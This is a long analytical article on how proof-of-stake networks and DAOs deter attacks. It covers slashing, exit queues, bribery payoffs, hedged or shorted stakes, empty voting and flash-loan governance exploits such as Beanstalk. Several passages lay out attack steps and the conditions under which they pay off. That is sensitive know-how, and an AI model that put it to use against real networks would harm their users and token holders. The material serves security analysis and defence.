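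## Can a protocol punish the attacker without the price falling?

A protocol has no control over its token's price, but it does control the coins that validators have locked up in it. Suppose the 10% holder in the running example attacks and the protocol confiscates its entire stake. L then equals S, and the deterrence inequality reduces to

B < $1 billion − dH.

Without a hedge, the holder loses $1 billion whatever the price does, compared with $300 million from a 30% fall in price alone.

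### How slashing works

Validators sign all their blocks and votes with a private key, so two contradictory messages signed with the same key prove that its owner broke the rules or let someone else use it. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, lists the two voting offences from Casper and a third, proposing two different blocks for the same time slot. Anyone who has received two contradictory messages can pass them to a validator, which puts them in a block. Every computer on the network then checks the signatures and deducts the penalty, without anyone having to judge the offender's intent.

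The offender pays in stages. Under Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, the rules introduced in 2025, it immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or 0.0078 ether on the minimum deposit of 32. The protocol removes it from the network but keeps its coins for about 36 days and treats it as absent for all of that time, which costs roughly another 0.05 ether at the current level of staking. On day 18 it also pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how much stake the protocol has slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence:

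share of balance lost = 3 × slashed stake ÷ total stake, up to 100%.

A lone offender with 32 ether loses about $140, nearly all of it for the enforced absence. The table uses the stake and ether price of autumn 2026 to show how the correlation penalty grows when many validators offend together.

| Stake slashed in the same period | Share each offender loses | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| One validator with 32 ether | 0.0002% | $0.17 |
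| 1% of all stake | 3% | $31 million |
| 10% | 30% | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | 60% | $12.4 billion |
| One third | 100% | $34 billion |

A group with twice the stake loses twice the fraction of its coins, so it loses four times as many coins. It loses all of them if it holds a third of the total stake, the share an attacker needs to finalise two conflicting histories. eth2book.info's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online guide to Ethereum's design, explains that the penalty multiplier was one at launch and that developers raised it to two and then three while operators got used to the system. With a multiplier of one, attackers with a third of the stake would have kept about two thirds of their coins.

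The initial penalty, by contrast, fell in 2025. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows that it rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1 ether for a standard validator before the new rules cut it to 0.0078. The same upgrade allowed a single validator to hold up to 2,048 ether. At the old rate of 1/32 of its balance, one mistake would have cost a validator of that size 64 ether. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, written while developers were discussing the change, describes formulas under which the penalty would grow more slowly than the balance, including one that would have taken about 9.5 ether from the largest validators. The adopted rule takes half an ether from them, so almost all of the deterrent is now in the correlation penalty.

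*The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, from a16z crypto, explains that many other networks have avoided slashing because an honest operator can lose money through outdated software. These networks rely on the price falling after an attack, or on a small group of reputable operators who can be held legally accountable. A small flat penalty is a weak substitute for a fall in price. If a chain takes 5% of the stake for double-signing, the 10% holder loses $50 million to slashing, while a 30% fall in price would cost the holder another $285 million.

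### Why the coins have to stay locked

Slashing works only on coins still in the protocol when the evidence arrives. Ethereum therefore limits how fast stake can leave. Under the 2025 rules, at most 256 ether can leave every 6.4 minutes, or 57,600 a day. At the level of staking that EconoTimes reported for September 2026, the owner of a third of the stake would need more than eight months to get everything out, even with nobody else in the queue.

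Validators who have already withdrawn their stake are a separate danger because they have no deposit left to lose. They still have their old keys, and if they once held two thirds of the stake, they can sign a new history that starts from a block of that time. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) puts the cost of this attack at zero. To defend against it, computers already following Ethereum's chain reject any branch that splits off before a certain point in the past. The time since that point is called the weak subjectivity period, and a computer that has been offline for longer needs a recent block from a trusted source.

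The faster validators can leave, the shorter this period has to be. *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025) proposes quadrupling the exit limit, which would roughly halve the period to about seven days and let the owner of a third of the stake leave in about two months. According to the meeting notes *cl breakout*, developers included the change in a test network for the Glamsterdam upgrade but left open whether the shorter period was safe. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* describes another approach, which caps the total number of exits over any two weeks, so that many validators could leave at once after a stretch with few exits.

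### What a briber has to pay

An attacker can pay stake owners to misbehave instead of owning the stake itself. Deb and colleagues, who work at EigenLabs, use this case to compare slashing with token toxicity, the claim that a successful attack punishes token holders by making the token lose value. They assume that an attack needs a third of the validators. They also assume that, without slashing, a successful attack makes the token worthless, which is the most favourable assumption for token toxicity.

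Each validator has a stake s and expects a reward r. The briber promises b₁ to those who join an attack that fails and b₂ to those who join one that succeeds. The validator ends up with the following:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No slashing, refuses the bribe | s + r | 0 |
| No slashing, accepts | s + b₁ | b₂ |
| Slashing, refuses the bribe | s + r | s |
| Slashing, accepts | b₁ | b₂ |

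Suppose 3,000 validators have each staked $1 million and expect a reward of $30,000. A briber offers each of them $31,000 if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds. A validator who refuses gets $30,000 if the attack fails and nothing if it succeeds, so without slashing, accepting is better in either case. Every validator accepts, the attack succeeds, and the briber pays $3,000 in total to destroy $3 billion of stake.

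With slashing, a validator who accepts the bribe also loses its $1 million stake. The briber must offer more than $1.03 million for a failed attack and more than $1 million for a successful one. Bribing the necessary 1,000 validators therefore costs at least $1 billion, equal to a third of all stake.

The token toxicity calculation applies to validators too small to affect the outcome. A single holder with a third of the stake can prevent the attack by refusing, so it would want at least $1.03 billion to take part, even without slashing.

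The calculation for slashing depends on the price not falling. If validators expect a successful attack to lower the price by 30%, a validator who refuses the bribe is left with $700,000, so the briber needs to offer only slightly more than that. The total bribe falls to about $700 million. For small validators, then, an expected fall in price weakens the deterrent from slashing instead of adding to it.

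Some systems cannot rely on token toxicity to punish attackers. EigenLayer allows restaking, which means people can pledge staked ether as security for other services as well. a16z crypto gives the example of a small chain that relies on a tenth of all ether. If its validators attacked it, the price of ether would probably not fall, so slashing would be the only penalty.

Restaking also lets the same deposit secure several services. In *Robust Restaking Networks*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) show a case in which three validators with one unit of stake each can attack four services and take one unit from each, losing three units and gaining four. They also prove that a safety margin limits the damage from such overlaps. If every possible attack costs at least 10% more than it brings in, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the stake leads to a total loss of at most 1.1%, including any attacks that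 follow.

### A one-off loss against a running cost

Honest validators pay much less for this protection than attackers lose. Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018), in *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism*, worked out the difference by adapting Budish's two conditions to the 2017 Casper proposal. An honest validator's running cost is losing the use of its coins for a while, whereas a slashed attacker loses the coins themselves and everything they could have earned in future.

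They keep the zero-profit condition Nc = p, which sets the cost of locking up all N coins for one block equal to the block reward. A coin that could earn c in every period forever is worth

c / (1 − β),

where β is the value today of a dollar received one block later. They assume an outside attacker buys and loses stake equal to half of N. The attack is unprofitable if its value V is below ½Nc / (1 − β), and substituting p for Nc gives

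p > 2(1 − β)V.

With a discount rate of about 2% a year and a block every ten minutes, 1 − β is about 0.0000004, and the reward per block must then be about a millionth of V. The comparison figure for Bitcoin comes from an early estimate by Budish, which assumes the attacker pays only running costs and requires a reward of about 30% of V. Deterring a $1 billion theft would take around $1,000 per block under the first estimate and $300 million under Budish's.

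In the running example, the network needed $10 billion of stake for a 30% fall in price to deter a $1 billion theft. At a 3% return, that stake cost $300 million a year. If the protocol instead confiscates the whole stake of an attacker with a third of the total, $3 billion of stake is enough, and it costs $90 million a year.

Gui and colleagues are too optimistic when they apply the full loss to saboteurs who merely go offline. They concede in an appendix that it may be unclear whether an absent validator is malicious or has a network fault. Punishing the validator would depend on other users agreeing to exclude it.

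### When a protocol can single out the guilty

The comparisons so far assume that the protocol can identify attackers and take their coins in time. Budish and colleagues examine when any protocol can do this. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" (EAAC) if it meets two requirements with all prices held fixed. Honest participants must always be able to recover what they invested. After any attack that makes honest participants accept conflicting ledgers, the attackers must at some point hold less than they invested. The definition doesn't count what the attackers gain elsewhere, so an EAAC protocol guarantees that they are penalized, but the penalty may be smaller than the gain.

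**Honest participants may be offline.** No protocol that keeps working under this condition can be EAAC if the attacker has half the resources. In the proof, the participants form two equal groups, X and Y. X, the attacker, stops communicating with Y and builds its own ledger, as it would if everyone in Y were offline. Y is honest, hears nothing from X and also carries on. When X later publishes its ledger, a newcomer sees two conflicting ledgers, each of which could have been built by honest participants while the other group was offline. The messages would be identical if X were honest and Y were the attacker, so a rule that confiscates X's coins for the attack would also confiscate them when X is innocent.

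This rules out targeted punishment of majority attackers on Bitcoin and on longest-chain proof-of-stake protocols such as Ouroboros and Snow White. Those proof-of-stake protocols can confiscate coins for some contradictory signatures, but they can't guarantee a penalty for every successful attack. Ethereum needed both of its main changes to make such a guarantee possible. Proof of stake gave it coins to confiscate, and Casper made approval depend on two thirds of the stake. The inactivity leak helps by giving honest validators a strong reason to stay online.

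**Messages may take arbitrarily long.** Suppose all honest stakers stay online but nobody knows the longest possible message delay between them. An attacker with a third of the stake can then escape punishment. The proof uses three groups with equal stakes, where X and Z are honest and Y is malicious. Messages between X and Z are delayed, while Y can talk to both. Y pretends to each honest group that it has heard nothing from the other. Either honest group together with Y has two thirds of the stake, which is enough to approve transactions, so two conflicting ledgers grow. Y withdraws its stake and sells it on both. By the time X and Z hear from each other, Y has no stake left to be confiscated or to lose value if the price collapses.

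A real chain therefore has to keep stake locked for longer than a communication failure could plausibly last. Ethereum's slow exits do this if, in an emergency, its validators could reach one another by other means within a known time. Proposals to speed up withdrawals depend on an estimate of how long validators would take to do so.

**Messages arrive in time and stakers are active.** Here targeted punishment is possible against an attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues prove it by designing a protocol based on Tendermint, an existing voting protocol. It normally runs at the speed of the network, in seconds or less, but assumes that messages can take days or weeks during an attack. It has to solve three problems:

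- Any two conflicting approvals must contain contradictory votes from at least a third of the stake, which together form a certificate of guilt.
- Honest validators must receive that certificate before the guilty can withdraw. The protocol adds a third stage of voting to Tendermint's two and keeps stake locked for long enough.
- Honest validators must then agree on a new starting ledger without the guilty stake, even though they have just failed to agree on the old one. They use a slower procedure, which waits for the longest possible delay in every round.

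The third problem is hard because the attacker may have more stake than it needed for the attack. If it starts with 60% of all stake and the protocol confiscates the third of the total that was used in the attack, it still owns 40% of what remains, enough to block a vote that requires two thirds. The slower procedure avoids this by requiring only a majority, which honest validators have as long as the attacker began with less than two thirds.

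Spare stake also makes the punishment lighter. An attacker needs to double-sign with only a third of the total stake, and the protocol can't take coins that weren't used to break a rule. An attacker with exactly a third of the stake can lose all of it, but one with 60% keeps 44% of its coins, and one with just under two thirds keeps half. Larger attackers therefore lose a smaller share of their stake, though they lose the same number of coins.

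The guarantee ends at two thirds of the stake, because an attacker with that much can approve blocks without any honest votes. A protocol could raise the limit to 80% by requiring 80% of the stake to approve each block, but then anyone with 20% could stall the chain by switching off their own validators.

Ethereum's deposits, voting and withdrawal delays resemble this protocol's, but Ethereum doesn't use the three-stage vote. The theorem proves that such a design can exist, not that Ethereum's rules would catch every attacker with less than two thirds of the stake.

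### What slashing can't reach

Looting a treasury by vote breaks no rule that software can check, so L is zero in governance attacks. Any penalty has to come from a fall in the price or from outside the protocol.

Most censorship and vote withholding also go unslashed, because neither produces contradictory signatures. A majority attacker can even censor the evidence of its own double-signing.

In these cases users can still adopt a new version of the ledger that removes the accused validators' stake. a16z crypto notes that this works only if enough people agree on it. The punishment then depends on a public argument about who is guilty, which the attacker can join.

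Slashing also doesn't take away what the attacker earns off the chain. If the 10% holder has bet $4 billion against the token, it gains $1.2 billion from a 30% fall in the price, more than the $1 billion the protocol can confiscate. Gui and colleagues suggest that removing the attacker's coins from the supply might push the price up and turn the bet into a loss. That again requires users to agree quickly on whose coins to remove.

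Users can reduce the gain from double-spending. In June 2023 the assets on Ethereum were worth about $410 billion and the stake securing them $33 billion, but Deb and colleagues argue that an attacker could have taken only a small part of the difference. Reversing a trade between two tokens on the same ledger undoes both sides. An attacker profits when the other side can't be reversed, for example when an exchange has paid out dollars or a bridge has released coins on another chain. Even then, the attack works only if the attacker reveals its second history before users can clearly tell which history came first. An exchange is safe if it waits until after that point to pay out.

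Slashing normally destroys the confiscated coins, so the victims get nothing. Deb and colleagues propose letting users buy insurance against a reversed transaction and paying the claims out of the attacker's stake.

### Whom slashing has punished

According to Spark, a cryptocurrency company, fewer than 500 of more than 1.2 million Ethereum validators have been slashed since 2020, or about one in 2,400. Most had made a mistake. eth2book.info attributes one case to a validator's attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to proposers, and all the others to operators who ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps as a backup.

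In one of the larger incidents, on 10 September 2025, the protocol slashed 40 validators for conflicting votes. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that most were linked to Ankr, a company that runs validators for others. One validator lost about 0.3 ether, then worth $1,300. If all 40 lost that much, the total would be $52,000. Forty validators are far too few to trigger a noticeable correlation penalty.

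This record provides little evidence about how well slashing deters large stakeholders. There has been no large double-signing attack, which may mean that the threat works or that nobody with a third of the stake wanted to attack. No group close to that size has incurred the full penalty, so the most important part of the penalty schedule is untested. The smaller penalties have fallen mainly on careless operators. eth2book.info calls the old initial penalty unduly harsh on small stakers and argues for abolishing it, and the 2025 rules cut it almost to zero.

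Accidents have also led people to question whether punishment should be automatic. In August 2023 the Cosmos Hub, a proof-of-stake network, had to decide what to do about two of its validators that had double-signed on Neutron, a separate chain that borrowed the Hub's validators in return for a share of Neutron's revenue. In July, Neutron's developers had recommended a software update that they believed validators could safely install at different times. On 1 August the old and new versions differed on which transactions were valid, and the chain stopped.

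Under the Hub's rules, evidence of an offence on a chain that borrowed its security led to a vote by the Hub's token holders. David Rodriguez, an analyst at Blockworks Research, argued for slashing regardless of intent, because nobody can write an operator's intentions into software. Rodriguez made an exception for penalties large enough to change the security of the Hub itself. Neutron's founder, Avril Dutheil, wanted to spare validators who hadn't meant to attack. Dutheil said that if operators risked their stake whenever they helped to launch or restart a chain, they would become more cautious and repairs would take longer.

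About 91% of voters sided with Dutheil against the penalty while voting was still open, with a turnout of 14.25%, according to Blockworks' *Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill*. Leniency made sense for an accident involving two validators. But when stakeholders vote on penalties in proportion to their holdings, an attacker with a third of the stake has a third of the votes on its own punishment.

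## Can someone hold the votes without bearing the loss?

When a protocol slashes nothing, the deterrence inequality shrinks to

B < d(S − H).

The amount in brackets is the attacker's net exposure, which matters only when the price falls. A protocol or DAO counts votes at a different time, and it counts coins regardless of who would lose if they became worthless. A holder can therefore vote with a coin while betting against it elsewhere, or vote and then return it to a lender, or sell it before anyone else notices the attack.

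### Betting against one's own coins

A short position gains value when a price falls. In the simplest kind, a trader borrows coins, sells them, and later buys them back for less to repay the lender. Futures and options can have the same effect. The table assumes no slashing and shows short positions of different sizes for the 10% holder in the running example, whose stake is worth $1 billion.

| Short position | Net exposure | Result if the price falls 30% | Result if it falls 7% |
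|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | Loses $300 million | Loses $70 million |
| $900 million | $100 million | Loses $30 million | Loses $7 million |
| $1.2 billion | −$200 million | Gains $60 million | Gains $14 million |

If the holder has a $900 million short, stealing $31 million makes the attack profitable. With a $1.2 billion short, the holder profits without stealing anything, and the profit grows the further the price falls.

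*Proof-of-stake at stake* (Lee and Kim, 2020) describes a destructive attack of this kind on proof-of-stake currencies. *SoK: Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency* (2025) sets out the steps. The attacker holds enough coins for a majority attack, borrows more, sells the borrowed coins, disrupts the network, and buys coins back at the lower price to repay the loan. Its profit is the difference between the number of coins borrowed and the number held, multiplied by the fall in price per coin. To profit from a majority attack on Ethereum, an attacker would have to own about 18% of all ether and borrow more than 18% on top of that.

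Slashing increases the short position a staker needs to profit from an attack. If the protocol confiscates the 10% holder's whole stake and the price falls 30%, the short must exceed $3.3 billion to cover the loss. If the price falls 7%, the short must exceed $14 billion, which is more than all the network's tokens are worth. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) considers Ethereum relatively immune to attacks that exploit small participants' indifference to the outcome, because of slashing. A hedged staker therefore has reason to prefer attacks that Ethereum doesn't slash, such as censoring transactions or stalling finality.

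An attacker can also bet against a rival's coins rather than its own. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026), in *Your Loss is My Gain*, study the tradable tokens that liquid staking pools issue. Ethereum schedules block proposers using random numbers that earlier proposers contribute, so a proposer can change the schedule by skipping its block and withholding its number. It can sometimes also build a branch that leaves out someone else's block. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to use these moves against a chosen pool. With 20% of the stake, the program reduced another 20% pool's block production by about 8.3%.

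They also found that when a pool earned higher returns, its token tended to gain against ether over the next six months. The correlation ranged from 0.11 for Mantle's token to 0.65 for Coinbase's. They assumed prices would follow the same pattern during an attack, and simulated an attacker with 25% of the stake who puts up 100 ether to short a smaller pool's token. For three such tokens, the trade made money in 58% to 92% of trials. The average profit was between 0.8 and 5.5 ether, while staking 100 ether honestly for 60 days would earn about 0.49.

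These profits are tiny for an attacker of that size, and the bet would have to be much bigger to matter. At the yield of September 2026, a quarter of all staked ether earns about 47,000 ether in 60 days. The simulation ignores any of this income that the attacker loses by skipping blocks, and losing little more than 0.01% of it would cancel the largest average profit. The correlation also doesn't prove that a brief, deliberate drop in a pool's returns would lower its token's price. But the case does show a gap in the deterrence argument, because the attacker doesn't own the token whose price falls.

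### Can the attacker collect on the bet?

Most of the research on large short positions concerns Bitcoin. Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Goharshady argued in 2024 that an outsider could short Bitcoin, buy mining machines to attack it and profit from the crash, because annual trading in Bitcoin derivatives was more than a thousand times the cost of the machines. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) replies that trading volume is the wrong measure. An attacker who spends $7.5 billion and wants to earn twice that from a 20% fall needs a short position of about $83 billion, but outstanding Bitcoin options peaked at about $56 billion over the previous year.

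The attacker also has to keep the position open until the attack succeeds. Exchanges close a short when the price rises so far that the trader's collateral may not cover the loss. DSHR's Blog calculates that if a short worth ten times its collateral had been opened on the first day of each month of 2025, nine of the twelve would have been closed within the month. If the price does collapse, many traders on the other side can't pay what they owe. Exchanges then cut the winners' positions, so the attacker receives only part of its profit.

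Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, add that building the position changes the market. Professional traders who quote prices lose money to anyone who knows a crash is coming, so they withdraw when they see unusual selling. In a simulation of Bitcoin trading, these traders detected the attacker after about 80 minutes. By the study's estimates, an attack in January 2026 would have cost $24.1 billion, and the attacker could have withdrawn about $1.02 billion in winnings.

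Building the position slowly doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker then has to escape notice for longer. If the chance of detection each day is p, the chance of detection within n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 10% a day, it reaches 96% after 30 days.

These obstacles are smaller for a large staker than for someone attacking Bitcoin from outside. The outside attacker would spend the $24.1 billion on machines and energy, whereas a staker already owns its coins and keeps them unless the protocol slashes them. The staker's short position has to cover only the fall in the coins' value. A validator with a third of the stake can also choose when to stall the chain. The Bitcoin attacker described on DSHR's Blog, who has 30% of the computing power, may have to keep the short open for up to 34 days while waiting for a lucky run of blocks.

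The objections still matter. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker captures half of the fall in price. Then the $1.2 billion short in the running example brings in $180 million instead of $360 million, and the holder loses $120 million overall. To profit from the fall alone, the holder would need a short of more than $2 billion, a fifth of the value of all the network's tokens. For the owner of a third of all staked ether, the equivalent threshold is $68 billion. Staked coins are also hard to hedge. If the price rises before the attack, the stake gains as much as the short loses, but the exchange immediately requires more collateral, which the locked coins can't provide.

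A holder who plans to steal can use a smaller short than one who plans to profit from the crash. It only needs to avoid most of its loss, so a short about as large as its holding is enough. Such a position is also harder to spot, as investors in ordinary companies discovered twenty years ago.

### Empty voting in companies

*The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) gives two reasons, besides the incentive to vote well, why company law ties votes to shares. A buyer can take over a badly run company by buying its shares, and the directors' authority rests on their election by people with money at stake. All three reasons assume that shareholders own the shares they vote.

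*Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2006) defines a shareholder's net economic ownership as the combined return on its shares and any contracts linked to them. An empty voter is someone whose votes substantially exceed that ownership. Net economic ownership corresponds to S − H in the deterrence inequality and can be negative.

Their main example is Perry, a hedge fund that owned seven million shares in King Pharmaceuticals. In late 2004 Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King. King's shares rose on the news and Mylan's fell, which suggests investors thought Mylan was paying too much. Perry then bought 9.9% of Mylan to vote for the purchase and hedged its entire Mylan stake, so it would lose nothing if Mylan overpaid and could still gain a lot on its King shares. Mylan abandoned the deal over accounting problems at King before its shareholders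 could vote.

Perry probably built this position without moving Mylan's share price much. Hu and Black explain how a bank can arrange such a position. The bank borrows shares, sells them privately to the fund, and signs a contract that passes all gains and losses on the shares from the fund to the bank. The fund has the votes without the risk. The bank owes shares but holds a contract whose value rises and falls with theirs, so it has no exposure either. The original lender still bears the risk but has given up the votes. No shares trade on the open market, so the price watchers in Wang and colleagues' model would see nothing unusual.

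A fund can also borrow the shares itself. Whoever owns a company's shares on a set day, the record date, may vote at the meeting, much like a DAO's snapshot. In 2002 the fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of British Land, a property company, but held over 9% of the votes at the shareholders' meeting because it had borrowed 8% of the shares just before the record date. It did so to support a proposal to break up the company. Hu and Black treat this case as less troubling, because borrowed votes can help an active shareholder overcome the apathy of the rest.

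They are more critical of a vote in Hong Kong in 2006. Henderson Land had offered to buy out the minority shareholders of Henderson Investment at a premium, and the share price had risen in anticipation. Holders of about 2.5% of the shares could block the deal. Unexpectedly, 2.7% voted against it, and the price fell 17%. Apparently a hedge fund had borrowed the shares, voted no, and then sold them short before the others knew the result. If so, the fund voted against the deal because its rejection would lower the price.

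Hu and Black collected more than 25 public examples of votes being separated from ownership. The legal scholar Jill Fisch questioned how much damage such "empty voters" could do. She told the American radio programme Marketplace that most shareholder votes are non-binding and that managers can ignore them (Scott, 2007). But when a DAO votes directly on the blockchain, code carries out the result unless someone has the power to stop it. In many circumstances, American rules also forbid brokers to lend shares for voting, while Compound's rules explicitly allow people to borrow its governance tokens.

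### Borrowing votes for seconds

Someone can hold a governance token most briefly by borrowing it with a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is reversed, including the loan, so the lender asks for no collateral.

The first known use of a flash loan in a vote was harmless. In October 2020 the BProtocol team wanted to speed up its proposal at MakerDAO, which issues the stablecoin DAI. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the team took a flash loan of ether, used the ether as collateral to borrow MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, and voted for the proposal. MakerDAO added safeguards afterwards.

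Beanstalk, another stablecoin service, had no such protection in April 2022. According to Halborn, its rules let holders of two thirds of the votes carry out an emergency proposal after 24 hours. The attacker deposited enough of Beanstalk's stablecoin to earn the right to make proposals, then submitted two that would empty the service's funds, presenting one as a donation to Ukraine.

The attacker waited 24 hours and then borrowed about $1 billion on 17 April. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports that the loan included $350 million of DAI. In the same transaction, the attacker turned the loan into voting power, won a two-thirds majority, carried out the proposal, and repaid the lenders. During the wait, users could read the proposals but could not see the votes that would pass them.

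Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the service's developers, reports that about $77 million was stolen in assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. Most of the remaining damage was therefore probably in Beanstalk's own tokens, which the attack made nearly worthless.

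The attacker had returned the borrowed money before the block containing the theft was complete, so S in the inequality was zero by the time anyone could react. A complete collapse in the price of Beanstalk's tokens could cost the attacker only the small deposit it had made to submit the proposals.

The developers blamed the way Beanstalk counted votes, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. An outside firm had audited the code, but the developers introduced the flaw afterward. Counting balances from an earlier block prevents this attack, because a flash borrower holds nothing when a block ends.

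### Borrowing votes for days

An ordinary loan can last through a snapshot. The borrower puts up collateral, which it gets back when it returns the tokens, and pays interest. At 5% a year, borrowing $13 million of tokens for a week costs about $12,500.

The borrower owes a fixed number of tokens, not a fixed number of dollars. If the price falls by 30%, the tokens in its wallet are worth 30% less, but so is its debt. The loan therefore acts as a hedge of the same size as the stake. With H equal to S, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes

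L + d(S − L) − dS = (1 − d)L.

Slashing is the only penalty left, and a lower coin price reduces it because the attacker can replace the confiscated coins for less. If a validator borrows $1 billion of coins and loses them all to slashing, replacing them after a 30% price fall costs $700 million. In a DAO vote, where L is zero, the borrower loses only interest and fees.

In early 2022, Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, was involved in two disputes over borrowed votes. In January, a contributor to the research group GFX Labs accused him of borrowing a large amount of MKR, presumably to vote in a MakerDAO poll. The poll was on a scheme for exchanging TUSD, a stablecoin whose website listed Sun as an adviser, for DAI at a fixed rate. CoinDesk's *Tron's Justin Sun Accused of 'Governance Attack' on DeFi Lender Compound* (2022) reports the contributor's claim that Sun returned the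 tokens before voting, after others noticed the loan. Voters rejected the scheme.

On 3 February a wallet belonging to Sun borrowed 99,000 COMP, Compound's governance token, worth over $13 million, and later sent 102,000 COMP to the exchange Binance. (The newsletter of Tally, a website for DAO votes, put the loan at 90,000 COMP.) The next day, an address that had received $9 million of COMP from Binance proposed that Compound accept TUSD as collateral. CoinDesk notes that nobody could prove the address was Sun's. Sun stood to gain, according to Tally, because he was often the largest supplier of TUSD to lending services and reportedly belonged to the group that had bought its issuer. The proposal would have let users borrow up to 80% of the value of their TUSD, and Compound would have taken on the risk that TUSD's issuer failed.

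Sun replied that the Compound team had known about the plan before the loan, according to AMBCrypto's *Justin Sun lands in fresh controversy, accused of ‘Governance attack’*. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, also denied that borrowing COMP to make a proposal was an attack. The new proposal failed. Voters had broadly supported an earlier TUSD proposal, for which Sun had also borrowed COMP, because it did not let people use TUSD as collateral.

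Compound's rules allowed the loan, and the proposal wouldn't have taken anyone's money directly, but the incentives resemble Perry's at Mylan. A voter who borrows COMP and owns a lot of TUSD gains if more people use TUSD, and doesn't bear the loss if COMP's price falls. People noticed the loan only because it involved a well-known wallet. PYMNTS (2022) points out that a rich person who wanted to vote quietly could spread the tokens over many small addresses.

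### Buying, voting and selling

Someone who buys tokens bears the risk of a fall in price only until they sell them. Feichtinger and colleagues reconstruct how Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing portfolios of tokens, faced two such buyers in November 2023. Interest in the project had faded after a theft in 2021, but the DAO still controlled various tokens.

Over ten hours on 16 November, the first attacker bought NDX, the governance token, on decentralised exchanges, assigned the votes to itself, proposed to give itself control of the DAO's assets, voted, and sold the tokens. Its vote still counted, although it no longer had any tokens at risk. One of the project's founders called on holders to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Nobody used the easier option of cancelling the proposal, which anyone could have done once the attacker's sale left it with fewer tokens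 than a proposer must hold.

Fearing another attempt, holders proposed to transfer the assets to a program that nobody could control, which would have locked them away forever. A second attacker appeared on 22 November. It had more tokens than the first, and there were too few opponents to outvote it. But the holders' proposal was a day older than the attacker's, and the attacker had bought its tokens too late to vote on it. If neither side gave way, the assets would be locked away before the attacker could take them. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew its proposal in return for about $10,000. The DAO then gave control of the assets to a group of former contributors.

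For the first attacker, S was positive while it voted but zero when the outcome became known, so it did not meet the condition that the attacker still holds its stake when the price falls. It risked only an early fall in price during those ten hours, plus trading fees and the difference between its buying and selling prices. The second attacker still held its tokens during the stand-off, but it had much less to lose from a fall in their price than from losing the assets it hoped to steal.

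A validator can't do the same on a network that locks deposits. It can still hedge the risk with a short position, or sell its liquid staking tokens if its stake came from a pool.

### Voting with other people's tokens

Some large voters don't need to buy or borrow tokens. In DAOs where token owners assign their votes to delegates, a few delegates often control a large share of the votes while owning few tokens. The inequality fails at S because these delegates own much less than they vote with, as does a staking company that votes with its customers' coins.

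Feichtinger and colleagues note that this can make a delegate cheaper to bribe than an owner. But most delegates vote under a known name or a long-standing pseudonym, and they would lose their reputation, future income and possibly their freedom if others found out they had taken a bribe. Pseudonyms weaken this protection. In January 2022, members of Wonderland, another DAO, discovered that their pseudonymous treasury manager was a convicted criminal who had co-founded a failed cryptocurrency exchange.

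Exchanges hold tokens for millions of customers and can often vote with those tokens. An exchange that did this would lose little if the token's price fell, because its customers own the tokens. It could lose business, but only if customers noticed and cared. Exchanges voted with customers' coins in the 2020 fight over the Steem network. In October 2022, Binance delegated customers' UNI, the governance token of Uniswap, but called this an accident and said it didn't vote with customers' tokens.

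### Renting votes

Owners can also rent out their votes while keeping their tokens. At Paladin, a lending service, they deposit governance tokens in a pool and earn fees. Renters pay for the pool's software to temporarily assign them the votes. Because renters never receive the tokens, they can't steal them and don't need to post collateral. Bribe, a rival service, sold all the votes in a pool to the highest bidder, according to PYMNTS.

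The renter owns no tokens, so its S is zero and its only cost is the fee. The owners still lose money if the renter's proposal lowers the price, but they don't control the renter's vote. They could refuse to rent, but a small owner's refusal rarely changes the result. Bribes can be cheap for the same reason.

Renting votes for an attack only works if enough are on offer. Feichtinger and colleagues examined Paladin's pools for three DAOs, including Compound and Uniswap, and found almost nothing in them, too little for an attack using rented votes alone. Of the 28 incidents they studied across all DAOs, 14 involved buying, borrowing or otherwise controlling tokens, and four involved some form of bribery. Some of that bribery is routine. At Curve, an exchange whose token holders decide which trading pools receive rewards, other projects openly pay those holders to favour the projects' own pools.

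Anyone can see the rentals at Paladin on the blockchain, so opponents can respond. They would lose that chance with a Dark DAO, a vote-buying scheme that Philip Daian and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a warning. Its software pays people for their votes but hides who has sold them and how many the buyer controls, so other voters would see only a normal-looking majority. The buyer's S would again be zero, and secrecy would weaken the remaining deterrents. A delegate who sold its votes could keep its reputation, and token buyers might think a harmful decision was an honest mistake, which could also make d smaller.

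Researchers have built prototypes for DAOs on Ethereum with different levels of secrecy. As of 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no Dark DAO in operation, although one that worked as intended would be hard to find.

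## Is concentrated stake safer than dispersed stake?

The 10% holder in the running example loses $300 million if an attack lowers the price by 30%, so a briber would have to offer it at least that much. But the holder can also attack on its own initiative, and it bears only a tenth of the damage. If 100 people own the same $1 billion of tokens, none of them can attack alone, but each loses at most $3 million from the fall in price and has little influence on whether it happens.

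### What a small holder's vote costs

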